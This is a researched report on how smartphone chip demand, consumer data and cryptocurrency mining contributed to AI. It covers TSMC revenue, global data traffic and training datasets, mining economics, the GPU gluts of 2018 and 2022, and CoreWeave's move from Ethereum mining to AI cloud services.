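| Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | 68% |

High-performance computing (HPC) overtook smartphones in 2022, at NT$932 billion compared with NT$889 billion. The latest shares come from *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

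The HPC column covers PCs, tablets, games consoles, servers and base stations as well as AI chips, so TSMC counts an iPad chip as HPC but not an iPhone chip. AI did not cause HPC to overtake smartphones in 2022. TSMC's second-largest customer, which TechSoda identifies as NVIDIA, provided less than 10% of TSMC's revenue that year. Even if all of NVIDIA's chips counted as HPC, including those for gaming cards, they brought in less than a quarter of the category's revenue.

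AI explains much more of the change since then. The Business Engineer matches TSMC's unnamed customers to companies and finds that NVIDIA provided 19% of revenue in 2025, up from 12% the year before, while Apple fell from 22% to 17%. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate Apple's share at 20%, which would still have put it slightly ahead of NVIDIA.

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell, but TSMC's smartphone revenue grew from NT$695 billion in 2021 to about NT$1.1 trillion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it was about NT$314 billion, or 21% of the company's NT$1.49 trillion total.

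### Did phones subsidise AI?

Smartphones saved AI companies time, because AI companies could order large chips from factories that already made small ones reliably. Smartphones did not subsidize AI chips in the strict sense, where one buyer pays so that another can pay less, because AI companies have not had cheap wafers. TSMC's gross margin was 46% in 2019, when phones brought in nearly half of its revenue, and 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so TSMC's owners kept much of the financial gain from a mature process.

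Good evidence supports the looser claim that phone sales covered costs from which AI later benefited. TSMC spent $14.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2019 and planned to put about 80% of its slightly larger 2020 budget into its 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre processes. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was about $3 billion a year at the time. TSMC's account of its 2025 technology shows that several versions of the 5- and 3-nanometre processes still serve both phones and high-performance computing. TSMC writes off most of its equipment over five years, so by 2025 it had largely written off the machines it installed for the A14 in 2020. Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still used the 5-nanometre family that year. Apple and the phone-chip designer MediaTek had by then moved to 3 nanometres.

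But AI benefited less than the size of that investment suggests. Much of it bought capacity to make phone chips, which AI companies could not use while phone makers were filling it. The two groups shared only the costs of research, the first production lines and raising yields. Sales of chips for PCs, consoles and servers also helped cover those costs, and without phones they might have financed the same processes more slowly.

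AI also needed technology that phone sales did little to fund. TSMC's CoWoS packaging places processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Phones use a more compact method, InFO, which stacks the memory on top of the processor. CoWoS began with specialised chips for communications and other industrial equipment, and the first product with high-bandwidth memory was an AMD gaming card in 2015.

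TSMC allotted about 10% of its 2020 budget to advanced packaging and the masks that carry circuit patterns, and Wei said that packaging alone would get less than $1 billion. When demand for AI chips jumped in 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on CoWoS packaging capacity. So wafer production, where phones had helped to build up capacity, was less of a constraint than packaging.

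Manufacturing processes have begun to separate too. In 2021 TSMC introduced N4X, which it describes as its first process focused on HPC. N4X belongs to the 5-nanometre family but allows higher speeds. A later process, A16, delivers power through the back of the chip to leave more room for signal wiring on the front. Culpium quotes Wei as calling A16 "best for HPC".

AI now helps to pay for new processes from an earlier stage. TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025 for both phones and high-performance computing, and AMD chose the process for its next AI chips. New processes are still expensive at first, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in gross margin that quarter to rising 2-nanometre shipments. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about four times as much as in 2019. Apple will probably take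 a smaller share of early 2-nanometre and A16 output than it did of earlier processes, according to Apfelpatient's summary of SemiAnalysis's work. If phone makers skip A16, designers of large chips will have to bear the low early yields themselves. In the example above, each working chip cost $13,000, which would have been far too much for a $500 graphics card, but an AI chip can sell for more than twice that cost.

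## How did consumer devices enlarge the flow of data, and did AI draw on it?

AI models need data to learn from as well as chips to run on. Cameras, PCs and phones supplied part of that data by letting billions of people publish photographs, video and text. But the amount of data people store and exchange is a poor guide to how much AI could learn from it, because most of it is copies and much of the rest is private.

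### Storage and communication from 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López's inventory covers storage and communication as well as computing. In the table, storage is the amount of data that all media, from paper and cassettes to hard disks, could hold if full. Communication is divided into broadcasting, which is one-way and mainly television, and telecommunication, which is two-way, such as telephone calls and the internet. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

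| Year | Storage, exabytes | Broadcasting, exabytes per year | Telecommunication, exabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.6 | 430 | 0.28 |
| 1993 | 16 | 710 | 0.47 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1,150 | 2.2 |
| 2007 | 309 | 1,890 | 49 |

Hilbert gives the two flows in megabits per second, and the table shows them as yearly totals. Hilbert and López at one point put all communication in 2007 at 1.15 zettabytes (1,150 exabytes), but that is the broadcasting figure for 2000. Later in the article they give 1.9 zettabytes for broadcasting in 2007, which fits their growth rate of 7% a year.

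Storage grew about 25% a year and telecommunication 28%, far more slowly than computing. From 1986 to 2007, the world's computing capacity rose about 270,000-fold and its storage about 120-fold, so computing power per byte of storage rose some 2,000-fold.

People could also keep much more of what they received. In 1986 all the world's storage could have held less than 1% of that year's communication, but by 2007 it could have held 16%. This mattered for AI because developers can train a model only on data that someone has kept. Hilbert and López caution that much of the growth was "copy-paste" duplication, and they could not tell how full the disks were.

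The inventory measures data in "optimally compressed" form, meaning the space it would take up with the best compression methods of 2007. Compression removes whatever a computer can work out from the rest of the file. Successive frames of a film are usually almost identical, for example, so a program can store the first and then only the changes. Compression can shrink video up to 60-fold and text up to sevenfold, so a disk holding 60 megabytes of uncompressed video could count as holding only 1 megabyte.

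Better compression thus increases the capacity of a link even if the cable stays the same. Hilbert found that digital telecommunication capacity grew 56.2% a year from 2000 to 2007 and divided the growth into three factors:

1.158 (more subscriptions) × 1.185 (faster links) × 1.139 (better compression) = 1.562

Over seven years, subscriptions rose 2.8-fold, the average link became 3.3 times as fast, and each bit carried 2.5 times as much content. Together, these changes made capacity about 23 times as large. Mobile phones drove most of the growth in the 1990s by adding subscriptions, while broadband was the main reason links became faster after 2000.

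Most of this capacity was idle, as was most computing capacity. Hilbert and López calculated that the world's internet connections could have carried 13.6 zettabytes in 2007 if they had all run at their advertised speed all year. The main networks carried about 68 exabytes, or 0.5% of that.

### Why games dominate a count of bytes

*How much information?* (2009), a study of American households by Roger Bohn and James Short of the University of California, San Diego, estimated that Americans consumed 3.6 zettabytes in 2008, or 34 gigabytes per person per day. That is nearly twice what Hilbert and López found for broadcasting in the whole world a year earlier, because the two studies counted differently.

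About 55% of the bytes came from computer games, 35% from television and 10% from films, according to *US residents gorging on data bytes* (2009), a report by the news agency AFP. Internet News' *How Many Zettabytes Do You Consume?* puts games at 18.5 gigabytes per person per day. (It calls this 67% of the total, but 18.5 is 54% of 34.)

Bohn and Short defined information as flows of data delivered to people, so they counted the moving picture a game shows for as long as someone plays it. The GPU calculates that picture in the player's home, so almost none of it crosses a network or takes up disk space. Hilbert and López counted games as storage, not communication, which explains part of the difference between the two studies. Without games, Bohn and Short's total falls to 1.6 zettabytes, which is still a lot for one country. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Hilbert and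 López's adjustment for compression.

Measuring data in bytes gives video far more weight than text. Uncompressed video at 1,280 × 720 pixels, with 3 bytes per pixel and 30 frames per second, takes up about 300 gigabytes an hour, or 5 gigabytes after 60-fold compression. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, at 6 bytes per word, takes in 90 kilobytes an hour, so an hour of the compressed video has about 55,000 times as many bytes as an hour of reading.

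The ranking changes when the measure is hours or words instead of bytes. According to Communications of the ACM, web browsing made up less than 1% of the bytes in the study, while the internet accounted for 15.6% of the hours and 24.7% of the words. Games contributed only a small fraction of the words. Word count is the more relevant measure for a language model, because it learns from text.

Even a measure that adjusts for compression can mislead. *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information and Communication* (Hilbert, 2014) reports that text rose from 0.3% of the compressed data in the world's information channels in 1986 to almost 30% in 2007. These figures cannot apply to all channels, since television alone provided 93–95% of all communication. They probably refer to two-way networks. "Text" also includes database contents, so most of it may not have been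 readable prose.

### Internet traffic since 2019

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimates how much data internet users send and receive. The first two rows below come from ITU's *Despite the rise of mobile broadband, fixed broadband accounts for 83 per* (2023), and the last comes from its *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025).

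| Year | Fixed networks, exabytes | Mobile networks, exabytes | Mobile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,991 | 419 | 17% |
| 2022 | 4,378 | 913 | 17% |
| 2025 | 7,300 | 1,500 | 17% |

Total traffic grew about 30% a year from 2019 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic, and about 18% a year from 2022 to 2025. The ITU says that since 2021 mobile traffic has grown 19% a year and fixed traffic 16%, yet the mobile share in the table does not rise. This is probably because the ITU revises its estimates for earlier years, so rows from different editions do not match exactly.

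The mobile share greatly understates the role of phones, because a phone's data use on home Wi-Fi counts as fixed traffic. Mobile data use also varies widely between countries. ITU (2026) puts average monthly traffic per mobile subscription at 20 gigabytes in high-income countries and 3.4 gigabytes in low-income ones.

More recent figures cover only mobile networks, which carried 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2.7 zettabytes a year and up 22% from a year earlier. The figures come from Telecompaper's *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3, FWA to drive growth* (2026), which summarises a report by the equipment maker Ericsson. Ericsson's totals are higher than the ITU's, at least partly because they include home broadband delivered over mobile networks. Ericsson forecasts 582 exabytes a month in 2032, which implies growth will slow to about 16% a year.

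Most of this traffic is video. Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* (2026) puts video at about 75% of mobile data at the end of 2025, and Ericsson expects 77% by the end of 2026. But video made up only about half of the traffic in four European networks that Ericsson examined in *Short-form dominates video traffic* (2025).

### Copies and new material

Network traffic measures deliveries, and one file can be delivered millions of times. *Virgin Media O2, BT, EE, Comcast, Openreach and toob Report Record Broadband* (Baburajan, 2026) describes surges on British and American networks in November 2026, when customers downloaded the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. If 10 million people download a 150-gigabyte game, networks carry 1.5 exabytes, but an AI developer who collected all of it would have only 150 gigabytes of distinct material.

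Video traffic can also grow without giving a model anything more to learn from, because more people can watch the same videos. YouTube said in 2017 that people watched a billion hours of its videos a day. At the time, users uploaded about 400 hours of video every minute, or 576,000 hours a day, so people watched about 1,700 hours for every new hour uploaded.

Uploads are a better sign of new material, and they are growing quickly. Digital Today (2026) reports that Ericsson found uploads growing faster than downloads at 43 of 55 mobile operators, partly because people create more content on their phones. But many uploads are video calls or private photo backups, which AI developers generally cannot collect.

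Cryptocurrency mining used a great deal of computing power but added almost nothing to the flow of data. A mining machine makes trillions of guesses per second and discards nearly all of them. The Bitcoin network publishes one block, a list of payments that usually takes up less than 2 megabytes, about every ten minutes. That is roughly 90 gigabytes a year, and all the blocks since 2009 total less than a terabyte. According to the ITU, an average fixed broadband connection in a high-income country carries 505 gigabytes a month, so it carries more data in two months than all of Bitcoin's blocks contain. The blocks consist of payment records and random-looking numbers, which would be of little use for training a general AI model.

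### Photographs and video

The clearest link between consumer devices and AI is in image recognition. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton University released ImageNet in 2009 with 3.2 million labelled images, and it later grew to about 14 million. They searched the web for pictures of thousands of kinds of object, then paid people online to check that each picture matched its label. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. An earlier standard collection, Caltech 101, had only about 9,000 images, far too few for a network as large as AlexNet to learn from.

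Smartphones can have supplied few of ImageNet's pictures. The first iPhone went on sale two years before ImageNet appeared, and many of the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which dates from 2004. Digital cameras, home PCs and broadband were the consumer products that made ImageNet possible. A larger Flickr collection of 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos, which Yahoo released in 2014, supports this. Apart from the iPhone, its 25 most common cameras were overwhelmingly the bulky models that keen photographers use. Yahoo's researchers suspected that these photographers were more willing than other Flickr users to let strangers reuse their pictures.

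Phones became a major source of data later. In 2018 Facebook trained image-recognition networks on up to 3.5 billion public photographs from Instagram, an app that people use mainly on phones. Users' hashtags served as labels, so Facebook did not have to pay anyone to check the images. Its best network learned from about 940 million photographs and then set a record of 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, about two percentage points above the previous best. That gain was modest for a training set nearly 800 times the size of AlexNet's.

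Image generators draw on a wider mixture of sources. In 2022 the non-profit group LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web images with captions, and the popular image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. The writer Andy Baio examined 12 million of the images and found that 8.5% came from Pinterest, where users collect pictures from other sites. Many others came from online shops and stock-photo agencies, so a large part of the collection was commercial photography. Nobody knows what share came from phones.

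Video collections depend more heavily on consumers. The 10 million images in Google's 2012 experiment with 16,000 CPU cores were single frames from YouTube videos. In 2016 Google released YouTube-8M, a labelled collection of about 8 million videos totalling 500,000 hours. In 2017, YouTube users uploaded more than that each day. Researchers thus used only a small part of the available video, which suggests that labelling and computing power limited the size of these collections more than a lack of footage did.

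### Text

Language models have relied less on data from phones. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit has built since 2008. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of this text down to 570 gigabytes and added books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By Bohn and Short's measure, an average American consumed 570 gigabytes of media every 17 days.

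Later collections are much larger but still tiny compared with internet traffic. FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and takes up 44 terabytes. The ITU's estimate for 2025 implies that the world's internet users generate that much traffic in about a sixth of a second. Traffic could therefore keep doubling every few years without noticeably increasing the supply of text for training.

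Consumers wrote some of this text in blogs, reviews and forum posts, which cheap PCs and internet connections made possible. But newspapers, companies, universities and governments wrote much of the rest. In C4, a collection that Google made from Common Crawl in 2019, the largest source was a patent website. Much of what people type on phones is private messages, which Common Crawl does not collect.

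AI developers can turn consumer recordings into text by transcribing the speech in them. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. At 150 words a minute, a million hours contains 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens. Reflection trained its Beam model on about 2,000 times as many tokens, so even a huge video archive yields little text by current standards.

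## What did cryptocurrency mining build, and what became of it?

Cryptocurrency miners bought hardware to win newly issued coins in a contest that rewards fast guessing. Bitcoin miners ended up with machines that can only mine. Ethereum miners bought millions of ordinary graphics cards, which lost most of their mining income in a single day in 2022. Many mining firms' most valuable asset today is a large grid connection, which AI companies need.

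### How a coin's price becomes demand for hardware

Computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. They hold copies of a shared list of payments, the blockchain, and add payments to it one batch, or block, at a time. Proof of work decides who adds the next block. A miner combines the new payments with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number. If the output is below a target, the miner wins new coins and the payers' fees. If not, the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the output, so miners can only make guesses as fast as possible. Anyone can check a winning guess with one calculation.

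The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, and the difficulty determines how many guesses a block takes on average. The network's software adjusts the difficulty so that blocks keep arriving at the same pace when machines join or leave (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). Ethereum's blocks came about every 13 seconds, and Bitcoin's target is one every ten minutes.

Suppose 100 machines each make one guess per second. A block takes 60,000 guesses on average, and the winner gets $100. Then 100 more machines join.

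| | At first | After 100 machines join | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Guesses per block | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Minutes between blocks | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Income of all miners, per hour | $600 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Income per machine, per hour | $6 | $6 | $3 |

Bitcoin's software recalculates the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks. Those blocks normally take two weeks, but only one if they arrive twice as fast. After the recalculation, the extra mining machines make the network harder to attack but produce no extra coins.

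Miners as a group therefore earn a fixed number of coins, and the number of machines worth owning depends mainly on the coin's price. Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour, with $1 for electricity and $2 for the purchase price spread over its life. If miners share $600 an hour, investors will add machines until there are 200. If the coin's price doubles, miners share $1,200 an hour, 400 machines can cover their costs, and the manufacturer suddenly gets orders for 200 more. If the price then falls back, each of the 400 machines earns $1.50 an hour. Nobody will buy another, but the owners keep theirs running because they earn more than the $1 they spend on electricity. So a fall in price can stop new sales completely while the hash rate barely changes.

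Bitcoin's price fell from a peak of about $126,000 in October 2025 to about $59,000 in late November 2026, but its hash rate fell only about 8% in a year, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). That was the first yearly fall in hash rate since China banned mining in 2021. The adjustment worked as in the example. After difficulty was cut on 14 November, the average hash rate recovered by 7.8%, to 1,033 exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second. On 27 November the difficulty rose 7.61%, which cut miners' pay for a given hash rate by 7.08%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

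The same figures show that older machines become unprofitable first, because they use more electricity per guess. On 23 November a miner earned $29.36 a day for each petahash (10¹⁵ guesses) per second. Bitmain's Antminer S21, a recent machine, makes 200 trillion guesses per second and draws 3.5 kilowatts. It would have earned $5.87 a day and used 84 kilowatt-hours, so it was worth running only where electricity cost less than 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. For an S19 from 2020, which makes 95 trillion guesses per second and draws 3.25 kilowatts, the limit was 3.6 cents, and few places have power that cheap.

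### Bitcoin's move from home PCs to ASICs

The first Bitcoin miners used the CPUs in their own PCs in 2009. Mining consists of making many independent guesses, which graphics cards do better than CPUs. Code for mining on graphics cards became public in October 2010, according to The Next Web (2018). A good card made 20 to 200 million guesses per second, according to the University of New Mexico's *Bitcoin Mining* lecture notes, while a typical CPU made a few million.

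From about June 2011, some miners used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. CoinDesk (2020) reports that these were about twice as fast as the best GPU. They also used less electricity, but they were hard to set up, and ASICs soon replaced them. Gizmodo describes an FPGA machine that went on sale for $2,000 in January 2013. A month later, the first Avalon ASIC miner was 60 times as fast and cost less.

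The hash rate of the whole network follows from the difficulty. A block takes about 2³² guesses (4.3 billion) for each unit of difficulty, and miners find one every 600 seconds, so

hash rate = difficulty × 2³² / 600

| Date | Main hardware | Network hash rate, trillion guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | GPUs | 0.1 |
| End of 2012 | GPUs and FPGAs | 21 |
| End of 2013 | ASICs | 8,500 |
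| End of 2017 | ASICs | 13 million |
| May 2022 | ASICs | 254 million |
| October 2025 | ASICs | 1,120 million |
| November 2026 | ASICs | 1,033 million |

The May 2022 figure is a one-day peak from The Defiant. Bitcoin mining difficulty reached its record in October 2025, then fell by about 20% to a low in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

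Bitcoin's hash rate rose 400-fold in 2013, faster than any general-purpose chip has ever improved. The ASICs of 2013 gained their speed by leaving out everything that mining didn't need, rather than by having better transistors than other chips. A designer can make that gain only once. From the end of 2017 to October 2025, the hash rate grew about 76% a year, as chips improved and miners ran more of them.

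Bitcoin mining uses no floating-point operations, because its hash function, SHA-256, only adds 32-bit whole numbers and shifts and compares their bits. Even so, in 2013 a popular Bitcoin statistics site counted each guess as 12,700 floating-point operations and reported that the network was faster than the top 500 supercomputers combined. The same conversion would now give Bitcoin miners 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, about 200 times the 8-bit capacity of all the world's AI chips. An analyst could count whole-number operations instead, but that total would not measure useful capacity either, because the machines cannot use those operations for any other task.

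A Bitcoin mining chip, or ASIC, contains many copies of a circuit that calculates SHA-256. It has no multipliers for a neural network's weights and almost no memory to hold them. It takes in an 80-byte summary of a block, tries billions of variations and outputs the rare result that passes the test. It can't be reprogrammed because the function is fixed in its wiring. When the chip no longer earns enough to cover its electricity, the owner can sell it to someone with cheaper power, mine a minor coin that uses the same function, use it as a heater or scrap it.

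### Ethereum's fleet of graphics cards

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, launched in 2015 with a mining algorithm called Ethash that suited graphics cards. According to Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, designers of such "memory-hard" algorithms wanted to keep ASICs out so that more people could afford to mine. For every guess, Ethash had to fetch 64 pieces of data, each 128 bytes long, from unpredictable places in a table that had grown to about 5 gigabytes by 2022. Memory bandwidth therefore set the limit:

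guesses per second = memory bandwidth / (64 × 128 bytes)

An RTX 3070 gaming card reads 448 gigabytes per second from its memory, enough for 55 million guesses per second, and an RTX 3090 reads 936 gigabytes per second, enough for 114 million. Miners could get slightly more by running the memory above its rated speed. Removing the card's other circuits would have helped little, because a specialised machine would have needed just as much fast memory. A few companies did sell specialised Ethereum machines, known as ASICs. McDonald found one miner with more than 300 of them, which ran at a median of 374 million guesses per second, well below the advertised 500 million.

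Ethereum's hash rate peaked at about 1,126 trillion guesses per second on 13 May 2022, according to The Defiant. Each Ethereum guess took far more work than a Bitcoin guess, so the two networks' hash rates cannot be compared; Bitcoin's was more than 200,000 times higher. McDonald estimates that Ethereum mining used 3.3 gigawatts that day, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6.

McDonald's data also give a rough count of the cards. The median card in a set of users' benchmarks drew 109 watts, and the power estimate for the day of the peak implies about 0.46 million guesses per second for each watt. That comes to 50 million guesses per second for a typical card, and

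1,126 trillion / 50 million = 22.5 million cards

This estimate leaves out ASICs and depends heavily on the mix of cards. If the average card had made 30 million guesses per second, like the old but popular Radeon RX 580, there would have been 38 million cards. At 80 million guesses per second, there would have been 14 million. One purchase supports the middle of the range. In 2021 the mining company Hut 8 spent $30 million on an estimated 20,000 to 60,000 cards with a total speed of 1.6 trillion guesses per second, or 27 to 80 million per card.

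If the world had 300 million gaming GPUs, Ethereum miners owned about one in 13 of them. At 10 teraFLOP/s per card, their fleet had about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, or 6% of AI Impacts' estimate for all GPUs and TPUs in early 2023. The fleet made 1,126 trillion guesses per second and read 8,192 bytes from memory for each one. That required 9.2 exabytes per second of memory bandwidth, as much as 2.8 million H100s have, and NVIDIA had sold only a small fraction of that many by early 2023. But the miners' bandwidth was spread over millions of cards with small memories and slow links between them, which made it much less useful for AI.

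Most of these cards belonged to people who had bought them to mine. McDonald analysed the machines in one mining pool, a group whose members share their rewards, and found that almost a third had hash rates low enough to come from a single card. Together these machines supplied 3% of the pool's hash rate, while machines with about six or more cards supplied 74%. Many gamers mined on their PCs while they were asleep or at work, but they contributed little of the total.

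On 15 September 2022 Ethereum's developers replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which people deposit coins for the right to add blocks. This change, known as the Merge, immediately ended Ethereum mining. The developers had planned it for years but repeatedly delayed it, and miners kept buying hardware. In April 2022 the Ethereum developer Tim Beiko worried about people who would "buy this $3,000 miner, and three months later it stops working", as Fortune (2022) reported.

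### The glut of 2018

Gaming cards went through two cycles of shortage and glut while Ethereum mining lasted. The first began in 2017, when the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from under $10 to nearly $800. NVIDIA had launched the GeForce GTX 1070 at $379, but by January 2018 shops often charged about $700 for it. Peddie estimated that miners bought 3 million graphics cards, worth $776 million, in 2017.

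Ether lost most of its value in 2018, and miners stopped buying graphics cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q3 FY 2019 Results* reports that sellers had ordered too many cards to keep up with the boom and were left with older models just as NVIDIA released new ones. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors that "the crypto hangover lasted longer than we expected" (Fortune, 2018). In the quarter that ended in January 2019, NVIDIA's gaming revenue was $954 million, 45% less than a year earlier. Its inventory had nearly doubled over the year, from $796 million to $1.57 billion, and it recorded $128 million in charges for surplus memory, boards and other parts.

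NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell by $785 million in a single quarter, as much as Peddie estimated miners had spent on cards in all of 2017. Peddie's estimate may be too low, but the supply chain also magnified the fall. When demand drops, shops sell their existing stock before ordering new cards, so the chipmaker's sales fall by more than the public's purchases. Mining was not the only cause. NVIDIA (2019) blamed "deteriorating end-market conditions" as well as stock left over from the crypto boom, and part of the fall came from lower shipments of chip modules for games consoles.

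NVIDIA knew more about mining during the boom than it told investors. *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, covers two quarters of 2017 in which gaming revenue grew 52% and 25% from a year earlier. NVIDIA could not track which gaming cards went to miners, but its sales staff, especially in China, reported that mining was behind much of the new demand, and internal estimates suggested the same. Its quarterly reports mentioned mining only in connection with a separate line of cards for miners, which gave the impression that gaming sales did not depend on mining.

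The SEC found that this broke disclosure rules, and NVIDIA agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The order gives no figure for the miners' purchases. Investors who sued NVIDIA alleged that it had misled them about as much as $1 billion of mining sales over two financial years, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Agrees To A $5.5 Million Cryto Revenue Fine*.

### Mining and the pandemic, 2020 to 2022

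The second shortage is harder to explain, because demand from miners and from people stuck at home rose together. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022, for about $15 billion. This must refer to separate graphics chips. Manufacturers shipped over 600 million GPUs in that time if we include the basic graphics in ordinary CPUs, and 10% of that would be far more than the whole mining fleet. Ethereum's hash rate rose by about 750 trillion guesses per second over the period, which at 50 million per card means 15 million more cards. At $15 billion, miners would have paid an average of $1,000 per card.

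NVIDIA tried to keep miners and gamers apart. In 2021 it released cards for miners with no video outputs and limited how fast new gaming cards could mine Ethereum. The mining cards brought in $526 million in their first three quarters, which McDonald converts into 28 trillion guesses per second, only 2.5% of Ethereum's later peak. Their sales then fell from $105 million to $24 million in one quarter (CoinDesk, *Nvidia Failed to Disclose Crypto Mining Revenue Impact in 2018, SEC Says*, 2022), although the hash rate was still rising. Miners evidently preferred gaming cards, which they could resell to gamers. NVIDIA's official mining revenue was therefore almost useless as a measure of demand from miners.

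Prices are better evidence of what mining contributed. The German website 3DCenter found that NVIDIA's newest gaming cards sold for about three times their list price in May 2021, when ether was near $4,000. By July, ether had fallen below $2,000, China had banned mining, and the cards sold for about one and a half times their list price. Ether and card prices both rose again in the autumn and fell in 2022. People kept playing games throughout, so mining probably caused most of these swings.

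Mining explains only part of the shortage, however. Games consoles, laptops and cars were also scarce, and miners had little use for them. The pandemic raised demand for electronics and disrupted factories, and mining then added unusually strong demand for graphics cards in particular.

The glut that followed also had both causes. NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell from $3.6 billion to $2.0 billion between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2023. The second quarter ended on 31 July 2022, more than six weeks before the Merge, so the end of mining did not start the slump, although ether had already lost about three-quarters of its peak value. Sales of PCs, most of which were unsuitable for mining, fell about 16% in 2022. NVIDIA (2022) expected charges of about $1.32 billion for the quarter, mainly for inventory. It attributed them to purchase commitments made during the component shortage and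 to a weaker economy. On an August investor call transcribed by MarketBeat, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could not accurately quantify how much the decline in mining had contributed.

The 2022 charge was ten times that of January 2019, but some of the increase came from NVIDIA's growth and from long-term contracts for parts, which it had signed in the belief that pandemic demand would last. The evidence supports mining as the main cause of the 2018 glut and as one of two large causes in 2022.

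### What happened to the cards

Before the Merge, Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor told The Block that other coins could support only about 100 trillion guesses per second, leaving around 90% of Ethereum's GPUs with no use in mining. Kiffer and colleagues tracked the coins that graphics cards could mine and converted their hash rates to Ethereum's scale. At least 41% of Ethereum's hash rate moved to these coins on the day of the Merge, but the arriving miners had to share rewards that had not grown. By March 2023 only about 12% remained, close to Vera's forecast, and mining income for a given amount of work was about an eighth of its level before the Merge. Some of the remaining miners were betting on higher prices, and one used his cards to heat his workshop.

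A week before the Merge, Ethereum's hash rate had fallen to 874 trillion guesses per second, equivalent to about 17 million graphics cards making 50 million guesses per second each. If 12% of them kept mining, about 15 million stopped within six months. Nobody has counted where they went, but many miners sold their cards to gamers, and TechPowerUp reported in 2022 that miners were selling off RTX 30-series cards. About 40 million new desktop graphics cards were sold that year, so even a third of the surplus would have competed noticeably with them. Used mining cards still worked well for games, so they could be reused in a way that Bitcoin mining hardware could not.

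Few of the cards went to AI work. AI developers with money to spend wanted data-centre GPUs instead. Some owners rented out their cards through online marketplaces. Hut 8 and HIVE, two large mining companies, moved their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing, but Kiffer and colleagues note that both reported major losses.

The computer scientist David Rosenthal argued on DSHR's Blog (2022) that most of Ethereum's electricity went to Bitcoin mining, so that the Merge cut the power use of cryptocurrencies by only about 35%. His estimate looks too pessimistic. Bitcoin's hash rate rose by roughly 30 exahashes per second in the following month. At 30 joules per trillion hashes, the new machines needed about 0.9 gigawatts, compared with the 2.5 gigawatts or so that Ethereum had been using just before the Merge. Some of those machines would have arrived anyway, and hobbyists mining on a few graphics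 cards at home could not easily switch to loud industrial ASICs.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to firms such as Microsoft and OpenAI, is the company that made the most of Ethereum mining. Three former commodity traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum with gaming cards, first in a Manhattan office and then in a New Jersey garage. After the 2018 crash, they bought cards cheaply from miners who were quitting. They renamed the company CoreWeave in 2019 and began renting out GPUs for rendering films and other work, while mining with any cards that customers weren't renting. By 2022, CoreWeave was one of the largest Ethereum miners in North America.

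CoreWeave's success in AI came mostly from new hardware, and its gaming cards did little of the AI work. In 2022 the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest openly available language model of its kind. It had trained the model on 96 of CoreWeave's A100 data-centre GPUs, each costing many times as much as a gaming card. CoreWeave ordered H100s early, borrowed heavily to buy more and stopped mining at the Merge. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to its IPO filing. Mining gave CoreWeave starting capital, experience of running thousands of GPUs and a reason to be in the GPU business before most AI companies needed its services.

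### From mining sites to AI data centres

Bitcoin mining firms had electricity to offer, though no GPUs. A large mining site needs a high-voltage connection, a substation, land and permits, and in many parts of the United States a new connection of that size takes several years to get. CoreWeave needed such sites, and the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific had housed thousands of CoreWeave's GPUs from 2019 to 2022. Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. That June, it agreed to convert 200 megawatts of capacity for CoreWeave's AI chips, and later agreements raised the total to 590 megawatts.

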